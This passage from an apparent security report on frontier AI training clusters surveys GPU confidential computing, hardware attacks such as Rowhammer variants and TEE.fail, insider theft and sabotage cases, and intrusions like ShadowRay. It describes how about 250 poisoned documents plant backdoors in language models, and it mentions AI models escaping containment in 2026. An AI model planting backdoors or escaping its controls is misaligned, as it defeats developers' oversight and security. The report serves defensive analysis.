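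The same bus carries checkpoints. Copying 100 gigabytes of state out of a GPU would take about ten seconds at this speed, compared with two seconds at the 51.6 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured in normal mode. The difference is trivial for a checkpoint every two hours, but it would be a serious problem for a system like ByteDance's, which can save the state as often as every training step.

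A newer standard called TDISP should remove much of the detour. It lets a GPU or network card join the confidential virtual machine directly. The bus hardware encrypts the data, so bounce buffers aren't needed. Both ends of the connection, and any switch between them, must support the standard. Nvidia lists support on Blackwell with compatible processors, but Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and drivers weren't yet available on their system.

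Confidential mode also makes faults harder to diagnose. It disables the counters and detailed timers that engineers use to see what a GPU is doing, since an attacker could use them to infer what the program is working on. Nvidia provides a development mode that turns the counters back on, but using it during a long run would mean giving up some protection.

### The criticism in the draft SL5 standard

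Thiergart and colleagues consider current commercial accelerators inadequate for SL5, partly because Blackwell depends on the host processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. If an attacker breaks the Intel or AMD protection, the GPU's own defences may not be enough. They want an accelerator that can block access to its memory no matter what the host does.

According to Nvidia's white paper, its confidential computing requires a host processor with TDX or SEV-SNP. One alternative is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and the host processor doesn't have to be trusted. Ascend-CC also checks the order of the tasks that the accelerator runs, because an attacker might combine several permitted operations to get data out.

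The draft also objects that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. This is slightly too broad for Nvidia, which promised protection against simple devices on the PCIe bus and on the host's memory in its white paper, published seven months before the draft. But Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and this matters more for SL5 because an OC5 attacker would certainly be capable of them.

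Thiergart and colleagues warn that confidential computing features take years to develop, so developers need to influence chip designs early. A confidential mode that is too weak for SL5 can still help against a dishonest cloud administrator or a criminal group that has broken into the host.

### Whether anyone trains frontier models this way

No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model in confidential mode. The users Nvidia names are running finished models. Apple is one of the largest. Nvidia says its GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, where they will answer users' requests. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, works with Dell to protect weights on customers' premises. Nvidia now also offers "Confidential Bare-Metal", which lets an AI developer control rented machines without trusting their owner, but Nvidia describes it as a way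 to deploy models. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most systems did not use confidential computing even to run models.

This pattern makes sense because a company that puts its weights in someone else's building has reason to distrust the operator, and a model that fits in one server avoids the network problem. Neither applies when a developer runs its own training cluster and spreads each job over thousands of servers. A developer might be using confidential mode for training without announcing it, since companies keep many security measures secret, but Nvidia would have good reason to publicise such a customer.

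## Laboratory attacks on accelerators and training data

Security researchers test the claims of chip and software makers by attacking equipment they own or rent. A successful attack is strong evidence that a protection fails under the conditions of the experiment, but those conditions may not match those of a frontier cluster. Several of the best-known experiments used a single workstation card, sometimes shared between two users, whereas a frontier cluster typically has one user and thousands of data-centre chips.

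### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge. If a program reads one row of cells often enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and change bits that the program isn't allowed to access. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it on a discrete graphics card.

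The researchers tested the attack on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attacker and the victim took turns on the card, and its error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single wrong bits, was off. The attack flipped only eight bits, but a single flip can be enough to ruin a model. In the 16-bit number format they tested, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut the accuracy of the image-recognition model ResNet-50 from 80% to under 0.1%. Four other image models failed just as badly, usually within eight attempts. Flips in less significant bits did almost no harm.

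These models were already trained and in use. During training, such a jump in one weight would probably disrupt the run visibly, and engineers could return to an earlier checkpoint.

Nvidia confirmed the problem and, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, recommended making sure that ECC was on. On the A6000, ECC slows machine-learning programs by 3–10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory, so some owners leave it off.

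In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. They attacked the same model of card, again without ECC, but this time targeted its page tables, which record where each program's data is in GPU memory. By corrupting these tables, an ordinary program gained access to everything on the card, including another program's encryption keys and the weights of a language model.

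The researchers then gained full administrator rights on the host computer, even with its IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. This takeover doesn't require a second customer on the GPU, so it could also matter on a machine with only one customer. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward, and Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice.

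ECC stopped all known attacks on GPU memory until August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated it. With ECC off, the attack produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. When flips are that common, two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. ECC can detect two wrong bits but not repair them, and if three are wrong, it may change the data to another wrong value without warning.

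With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. If this attack worked on a training GPU, a single card could interrupt a job about three times as often as all the unexpected failures in Meta's Llama 3 run combined, until the operator removed that server.

Lin and colleagues also gained administrator rights on the host while ECC was on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. A three-bit error was enough even with the IOMMU on, but two-bit errors worked only with it off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported this takeover on four card models, but the researchers demonstrated it only on the A6000. They rented the other three models from a cloud provider that did not let them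 turn on ECC.

Nvidia learned of the attack in April 2026 and published new guidance in August. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, Nvidia recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors, and using data-centre products where security matters more. A driver update can't fully fix the problem. Monitoring is also limited, because the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

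The GPUs in large training clusters use a different, stacked type of memory called HBM. *GPUHammer* reports no bit flips on an A100, and *GPUThor* reports none on an A30, the only HBM card it tested. Neither paper reports a test of an H100 or a Blackwell GPU. HBM isn't immune in principle, since Lin and colleagues cite tests with special equipment in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with 12,300 on their A6000. According to *GPUBreach*, Nvidia's notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be vulnerable. A working attack on HBM is therefore plausible, but nobody has published one for a training GPU.

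### Leaks between users

An attacker can sometimes read another user's data without corrupting anything. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, a program could read what the previous program had left in "local memory", a small, fast area beside the processing cores. Google confirmed the same flaw in some Imagination GPUs. The attacker only had to run an ordinary GPU program on the same machine as the victim.

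The researchers demonstrated the leak on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer graphics card, while the victim used a language model with seven billion parameters. Each query leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. The weights of the model's last layer were too large to collect from the leak, so the attack did not steal the model and relied on the victim using an open one that the attacker could also download.

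By February 2024, Apple and Qualcomm had fixed some devices and Imagination had released a fix to its customers, while AMD was still investigating. Nvidia said the flaw did not affect its GPUs. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that Nvidia may have learned from earlier research that found similar leaks in its products. LeftoverLocals is a reason to reset GPUs between jobs, as NIST's supercomputing guide advises, but it poses little danger to a cluster where one developer runs everything.

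In machines with several GPUs, a program on one GPU can use a side channel to infer what is happening on another, for example from small delays on hardware that both use. *GPUThor*, by Lin and colleagues, mentions two studies of this kind: *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) and *NVBleed* (2025), which covers the links between Nvidia GPUs. It lists both among studies that extracted information such as pixels and model parameters from GPUs.

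Jain and colleagues describe a stronger version of the threat, in which another customer's GPU reads a neighbouring GPU's memory or intercepts its traffic over the shared links. Both versions assume a hostile program on a connected GPU. A large training job normally fills every GPU in a server, so an outside customer cannot run one there. The attacker would already have to be inside the job, where reading the weights directly is easier than inferring them from delays.

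### Escape from a container

The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects containers to a server's GPUs. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take over the host with full administrator rights. Wiz's researchers demonstrated the attack by running a harmless command on the host, using a container definition of only three lines.

The attacker needs only a way to get the host to start the container, not an account on the host. Wiz was most worried about clouds where several customers run their own containers on shared machines, because one customer could use the flaw to reach the data and models of all the others. The flaw was in software on the host, so the type of memory that may protect an A100 from Rowhammer did not protect against it.

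Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin. Nvidia published a security bulletin in July, with a fix in version 1.17.8 and a setting that operators could change if they couldn't update at once. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's public record, lists its severity as 9.0 out of 10. Within a day of the record's publication, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added an assessment that nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw. Because it was made so early, that assessment is weak evidence about later use. Attackers did exploit ShadowRay, another flaw in AI software.

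A cluster with one tenant is less exposed but still vulnerable. Wiz points out that the attack arrives inside the container, so the host doesn't have to be reachable from the internet. An attacker could tamper with an image in a repository or trick a developer into using a malicious one. Training teams regularly build on outside images, and administrator rights on one host may be enough to reach the checkpoints.

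The patch fixed this flaw, but Wiz had found a similar one in the same toolkit the year before. Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between users and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtual machines. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but two complete container escapes in two years support it.

### A cheap device against confidential computing

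In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the processors that confidential computing depends on. The attacker places a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and records the encrypted traffic. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). That is within the budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker, but the work takes far more skill than RAND assumes an amateur has.

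The attack exploits a weakness in how Intel and AMD encrypt memory. According to SC Media, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory location always produces the same encrypted text. Repeated patterns in the encrypted text can therefore reveal the data. The researchers recovered secret keys from both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

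Anyone who holds such a key can sign false statements about a machine. The researchers forged a statement with nonsensical contents, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. They also used stolen keys against Nvidia's confidential computing, so that AI programs could run without any protection. A dishonest operator with a forged statement could presumably get a key server to release the key to a customer's weights.

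AMD won't fix the problem. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. According to the forum post, Intel takes the same position, and a processor update can't repair the memory encryption. The remaining remedy is to control physical access to the servers, which is difficult for a customer who rents them.

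TEE.fail supports the objection in the draft SL5 standard that Nvidia's GPUs depend too much on the host processor. It also makes Nvidia's distinction between "basic" and "sophisticated" physical attacks look doubtful, since the attack needed only cheap equipment. The researchers did not test Nvidia's own Vera processors.

An attacker with physical access can use simpler methods on a machine without confidential mode. Jain and colleagues cite the Hermes experiment, in which an observer perfectly reconstructed a neural network from recorded traffic between the processor and the GPU. Confidential mode still helps against this kind of tap.

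### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also influence a model without touching the cluster, by planting documents that the developer later collects for training. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the attack's success depends on the absolute number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

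Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach each model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the backdoor was to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

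A likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Ordinary tests may miss such a backdoor because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They also tested fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They repeated some of these tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

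The experiments don't establish that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of Llama 3's 405 billion. The backdoors planted during this first stage of training were simple and mostly harmless, unlike a hidden tendency to write insecure code. Those models also didn't go through the safety training that a commercial model receives afterwards. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

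The study also starts with the poisoned documents already in the training set. A real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's filters, which might well catch pages that end in hundreds of random words. Someone with write access to the cluster's data store could skip that step by adding documents after filtering. Encryption and attestation would not help, because the machines would be running the approved software on the wrong data. Developers need to control and record every change to the data between filtering and training.

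### Results for a cluster with one tenant

The table sorts the main experiments by how directly they apply to a training cluster with a single tenant and current data-centre chips.

| Experiment | Tested on | What the attacker needs | Relevance to such a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIAScape | Nvidia Container Toolkit up to version 1.17.7 | A malicious container that the host starts | Direct, if the software is out of date |
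| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Physical access to a server | Direct, if the cluster relies on confidential mode with these processors |
| Data poisoning | Models with up to 13 billion parameters | About 250 documents in the training data | Likely for simple backdoors, but untested at frontier scale |
| GPUBreach and GPUThor | Workstation cards with GDDR6 memory | An ordinary program on the GPU | Possible, but nobody has shown it on HBM |
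| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 without ECC | A GPU shared with the victim | Low |
| LeftoverLocals | AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and some Imagination GPUs | A GPU shared with the victim | Low |

Attacks that depend on a hostile tenant sharing the hardware drop to the bottom of the ranking. Those at the top come through software, physical access or data, and a developer with its own cluster has to deal with them as much as a cloud customer does. Most of these attacks are also only one step in a theft, since the intruder would still have to copy out the weights.

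None of these experiments is evidence that anyone has attacked a frontier cluster in this way. The gaps in the table aren't evidence of safety, because university researchers test the hardware they can afford, and an A6000 is much easier to get than a rack of Blackwell GPUs. None of the hardware experiments involved Google's TPUs. A state with a large budget could buy current accelerators and test them in private, and it would have no reason to publish the results.

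## Theft, leaks and sabotage by people with access

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). As of October 2026, there still appears to be no confirmed case. The best-known incidents involving insiders are two leaks of weights that developers had already shared, two disputes over confidential files, and one accusation of sabotage.

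### Weights that developers had already handed out

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. Applicants Meta approved could download the weights once they accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week after the release, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer.

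These leaks are not confirmed thefts if "theft" means taking weights from a developer that was keeping them to itself. Meta and Mistral had given the files to outsiders, and somebody then broke the terms. The result for the developer is much the same as after a theft, since it can't recall copies that strangers have downloaded.

An egress limit on Meta's training cluster would not have prevented the leak, because Meta deliberately sent the files to researchers. Meta could have kept the weights and let researchers query the model through an interface, but many of them wanted to study or modify the weights. Mistral's customer presumably needed only to run the model, so confidential computing on the customer's machines might have helped.

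### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft is of training cluster designs rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its data centres, and he had access to confidential information about the hardware and software. In January 2026, a jury found that he had stolen trade secrets. Much of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which sets out the prosecution's pre-trial allegations. It groups the trade secrets into seven categories, which cover three parts of a cluster.

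| Part of the cluster | Information taken |
|---|---|
| TPUs | Specifications of the chip's main components; designs of chips, machines and whole systems; software that divides work among TPUs |
| GPUs | Designs of Google's own GPU machines and systems; software that divides work among GPUs |
| Network | Designs and software for the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over work from a server's main processor |

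The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), which the later one replaced, was more specific about some of the files' contents. It mentioned specifications for TPU version 4 and for version 6, which Google had not yet introduced when Ding copied the files. It also mentioned the design of the cluster management system, the software that assigns jobs to machines.

None of the categories includes model weights, checkpoints or training data. The files were valuable mainly to someone who wanted to build a similar cluster, and Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, that proposed to do roughly that. According to a company document, Zhisuan only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform of ten thousand accelerators. Detailed knowledge of the management software could also help an intruder plan an attack on Google, but prosecutors did not accuse Ding of using it that way.

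Published figures for the size of the theft differ because they count different things. The first indictment alleged the theft of more than 500 confidential files, and the second more than 1,000. The trial evidence covered over 2,000 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors called 105 of the documents trade secrets.

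### Nineteen months without detection

Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that this method evaded Google's data loss prevention system, which monitored certain transfers. It probably worked because a new PDF lacks the original file's name, format and labels.

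An egress limit would not have stopped him either, because documents are so much smaller than weights.

The superseding indictment gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading files |
| 13 June 2022 | He starts receiving emails about a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up |
| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents his own company to investors in Beijing |
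| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files from China, to a second personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him about the new uploads |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns about the Beijing presentation, locks his laptop and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing |

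Google did not discover the first upload for more than 19 months. It found the December uploads within six days, so its monitoring could catch this kind of behaviour. Ding told the investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information in his possession.

That statement was false. In January 2024, the FBI found more than 1,000 confidential files in his first account. According to the trial evidence, he had also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned.

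Google had kept records of his network activity, so it could have discovered the first year of copying on 8 December. It searched them only three weeks later, after learning of the investor presentation. Requiring a search of an employee's full history after any suspicious upload would have been an inexpensive way to avoid this delay.

Ding also got around the controls on his location. While he was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December. Google had an automatic warning for when an employee's login and badge appeared in different places. The scans should have triggered it if Ding used the network from China on those days without disguising his location, but the indictment does not mention a warning. An entrance camera recorded the other employee, and investigators watched the footage on about 29 December.

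### How widely Google shared the documents

Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about who could read the files. According to the superseding indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs required them. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently, Bloomberg Government reported.

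Under US law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Prosecutors therefore had to emphasise Google's guards, cameras, two-factor logins and staff training, while the defence had to emphasise gaps in its security. The jury sided with the prosecution, but measures can be reasonable in law and still fail to stop a determined employee. Both descriptions could also be partly true, because some documents may have been much more restricted than others.

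If the defence was right about the 160,000 people, access to many of the files resembled the weakest level in RAND's scheme for protecting methods, where any employee can read a team's documents. Ding worked mainly on software for GPUs, so stricter compartmentalization might have kept him from some of the designs for TPUs and network cards, but it would not have kept him from the GPU files he needed every day.

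### The verdict and the reduced conviction

After an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Trade-secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew the act would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

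In June 2026, District Judge Vince Chhabria denied Ding's request for acquittal or a new trial but postponed his decision on this question of intent, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he overturned all seven espionage convictions and left the seven theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

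Judge Chhabria's reasoning depended on timing. Ding copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of plans involving the Chinese government came from late 2023, when he applied to a state-backed talent programme. By then, Chhabria wrote, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that Ding intended to give it trade secrets. Descriptions of the case as proven Chinese espionage are therefore out of date.

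On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum for each theft count was ten years. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, but the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

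According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing his conviction and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related entities. China's commerce ministry objected, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported.

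The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment describes a signed agreement to exchange a 7% stake for capital, which doesn't establish that the money was paid.

The defence told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors said the documents let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. The theft convictions don't establish how much the documents helped Zhisuan, which his lawyers describe as defunct.

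### The ByteDance sabotage accusation

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later accused him of altering code to do so.

Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said that these claims were seriously exaggerated and that the sabotage had not harmed its commercial products or large language models. In November 2024, the company sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and demanded an apology.

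The $1.1 million ByteDance sued for fits its account better than the rumours. A company has a reason to play down an embarrassing incident in public, but it also has a reason to claim every loss it can prove in court. The figure is still ByteDance's own, and it may understate the damage because some losses are hard to prove and a former intern could not repay tens of millions. The lawsuit is also an accusation, not a finding against him.

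Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognise because research jobs often fail for innocent reasons. ByteDance's engineers also restart jobs to change code or data so often that the timing of one harmful change would hardly stand out. The company's log of code changes can help investigators trace a culprit but doesn't block the change. Two-party authorization, in which a second person approves sensitive actions, could block it if the reviewer understood the code. Requiring this for every experiment would be slow, so it is easier to justify for software that many jobs share and for the most expensive runs.

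### The xAI lawsuit

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued a former engineer in federal court in California. The company accused him of copying confidential information about its Grok models to a personal device in July, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI also alleged that he had sold about $7 million of its shares, tried to hide the copying, and admitted taking files when the company confronted him.

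In September 2025, a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order is meant to prevent harm while a case continues, so it does not establish that he stole anything. The alleged admission would be strong evidence, but the public account of it comes from xAI.

If the allegations are accurate, cutting off the engineer's access on the day he resigned would have been too late. The same is true of Ding, who finished his first series of uploads almost eight months before leaving. Companies would have to block or promptly review large transfers to personal devices and accounts by every employee with access to valuable files, including those who seem likely to stay.

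### What the cases have in common

| Case | Taken or damaged | Access used | How it came to light | Most relevant control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Meta had shared the files with researchers | Someone posted them publicly | Access through an interface |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | A customer had a copy | Someone posted it publicly | Protected hardware at the customer's site |
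| Ding, 2022–2023 | Designs of chips, clusters and software | An engineer's normal account | A public presentation prompted a search of the records | Narrower access and prompt review of uploads |
| ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | Colleagues' training jobs | An intern's position in the team | An internal investigation | Review of changes to shared code |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Confidential files about Grok | An engineer's normal account | The company's own investigation | Blocking copies to personal devices |

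As far as is publicly known, nobody in these cases had to break encryption, attack a chip or cross an air gap. Defences against those attacks do little to stop someone who has permission to read the files or change the code.

The record also suggests that vetting staff at hiring has limits. Ding had worked at Google for three years when he began copying files, around the time the first Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. A check in 2019 could hardly have revealed a conflict of interest that arose in 2022, though later checks might have.

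Colleagues can weaken a control without understanding why it matters. According to Bloomberg Government, the person who scanned Ding's badge was his former intern, who told Google that Ding had asked for the favour. Requiring a fingerprint or a check by a guard as well as a badge would have made this harder.

### The insiders who don't appear in the record

All of these incidents became public because the person responsible acted conspicuously or the company chose to disclose them. The people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model posted them publicly online. If Ding had not presented his company at an investor conference, Google might have known only about the files he uploaded in December. An employee working for an intelligence service would avoid such publicity, and a thief who sold weights privately would leave nothing online for others to find.

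Companies also have reasons to deal with insiders quietly. A lawsuit reveals to customers and investors that security failed, and a trial may require the company to discuss the secrets it wants to protect. Sabotage is even easier to miss, because an unlucky training run can also produce a model slightly worse than expected.

The American cases also reflect what prosecutors look for. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a US government group set up to keep advanced technology away from hostile states, coordinated the Ding prosecution. Its focus on China makes thefts linked to China more likely to become public than thefts by someone who joins an American competitor, which may end in a private settlement. The nationality of known offenders is therefore poor evidence of where future offenders will come from.

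The lack of a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights is also weak evidence that none has occurred. A theft could have gone unnoticed, or a developer could have discovered one and kept it secret.

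## Break-ins, physical attacks and AI agents

In publicly known cases, outsiders who broke into AI and scientific computers have mostly taken computing power and passwords. Two newer dangers appeared in 2026: Iran attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf, and AI models that developers were training or testing got out of the systems meant to contain them.

### Stolen logins at European supercomputers

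In May 2020, intruders targeted at least a dozen supercomputers in Germany, the UK, Switzerland and Spain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020). They logged in with stolen SSH credentials, the keys and passwords researchers use to access a remote machine. Cado Security, a security firm, believed the credentials were stolen from university staff in Canada, China and Poland, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*.

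The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so an attacker who breaks into one can steal credentials that work at another.

The break-ins are usually explained as cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations, but the evidence for mining covers only part of the wave. A thief who mines on someone else's supercomputer doesn't pay for the hardware or electricity. EGI's team connected mining with two incidents that "may or may not be correlated", SecurityWeek reported, and EGI (2020) had no evidence that the intruders had reached data centres in its own federation. The University of Edinburgh, whose ARCHER machine was among the first to go offline, said reports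 of mining there were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). The university also said it had found no sign that the incident had affected research or personal data.

The main harm to the scientists was losing access to the machines. Edinburgh had to replace every password and SSH key on ARCHER, and the Swiss national centre, CSCS, cut off all outside access while it investigated. None of these supercomputers is publicly known to have been training a large AI model at the time. The same kind of login would be more useful to an attacker on a training cluster, where a researcher's account often gives access to model checkpoints.

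### The ShadowRay campaigns

Ray is an open-source program that distributes AI work over many machines. Its developers designed it for closed networks, so anyone who can reach its control interface can start a job without a password. Many users connected it to the internet anyway, and attackers submitted their own jobs.

The first campaign ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and affected education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations, among others, according to *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found that intruders had controlled some of the machines for at least seven months. Ray's maintainers dispute that the open interface is a flaw, because they tell users to keep Ray on a strictly controlled network. There is therefore no corrected version to install, so each user has to set up the protection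 separately.

A second, larger campaign came to light in November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. That count includes decoys that security researchers had set up, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

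The attackers were particularly interested in clusters with A100 GPUs. They used only about 60% of a cluster's processing power so that its owner would be less likely to notice, and they hid their GPU use from Ray's display. One cluster they took over had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year at normal cloud prices. Several criminal groups competed for the same clusters and deleted each other's mining software. When GitHub, a site for sharing code, closed the account that distributed the attackers' programs, the attackers opened another within two hours.

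The intruders could have taken much more than computing time. Lumelsky and Elbaz found trained models, source code and user data on some of the machines. One server was connected to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's code, models and datasets, which a thief could copy in 40 minutes at 100 megabytes per second. (They say the archive would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because it would require at least 4,000-fold compression.) The attackers copied database passwords, but the report doesn't establish that they took any models.

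Oligo, which sells protection against this kind of attack, doesn't name the victims, so outsiders can't check how valuable the exposed models were. It gives no indication that a frontier developer was among them. Criminals with access to both the computers and the models may have chosen mining because it pays at once, whereas a start-up's specialised model may be difficult to sell. Their choice is much less reassuring about the weights of a frontier model, which would have obvious buyers.

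### Forums, keys and stored secrets

Other intruders have reached company systems outside the training cluster. In early 2023, someone broke into an internal forum for OpenAI employees and copied details about the company's technology from their discussions. The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to *The New York Times*, which revealed the incident in July 2024. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

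Training methods can leak through a forum even if no one accesses a weight file. This intrusion became known only because journalists found out about it more than a year later, so the public record of such incidents may be incomplete.

Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, disclosed in May 2024 that someone had gained unauthorized access to Spaces, its service for running small AI applications. It suspected that the intruder had read some of the secrets that users stored there, such as access tokens, which work like passwords. Hugging Face cancelled the affected tokens and advised users to replace theirs. Depending on its permissions, a token may let the holder download a private model or alter a public one. Hugging Face did not report that the intruder had done either.

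In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of that name. The contractors could use one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, although Anthropic had not released it to the general public. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said the contractors had not reached any model weights.

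### Attacks on buildings and shipments

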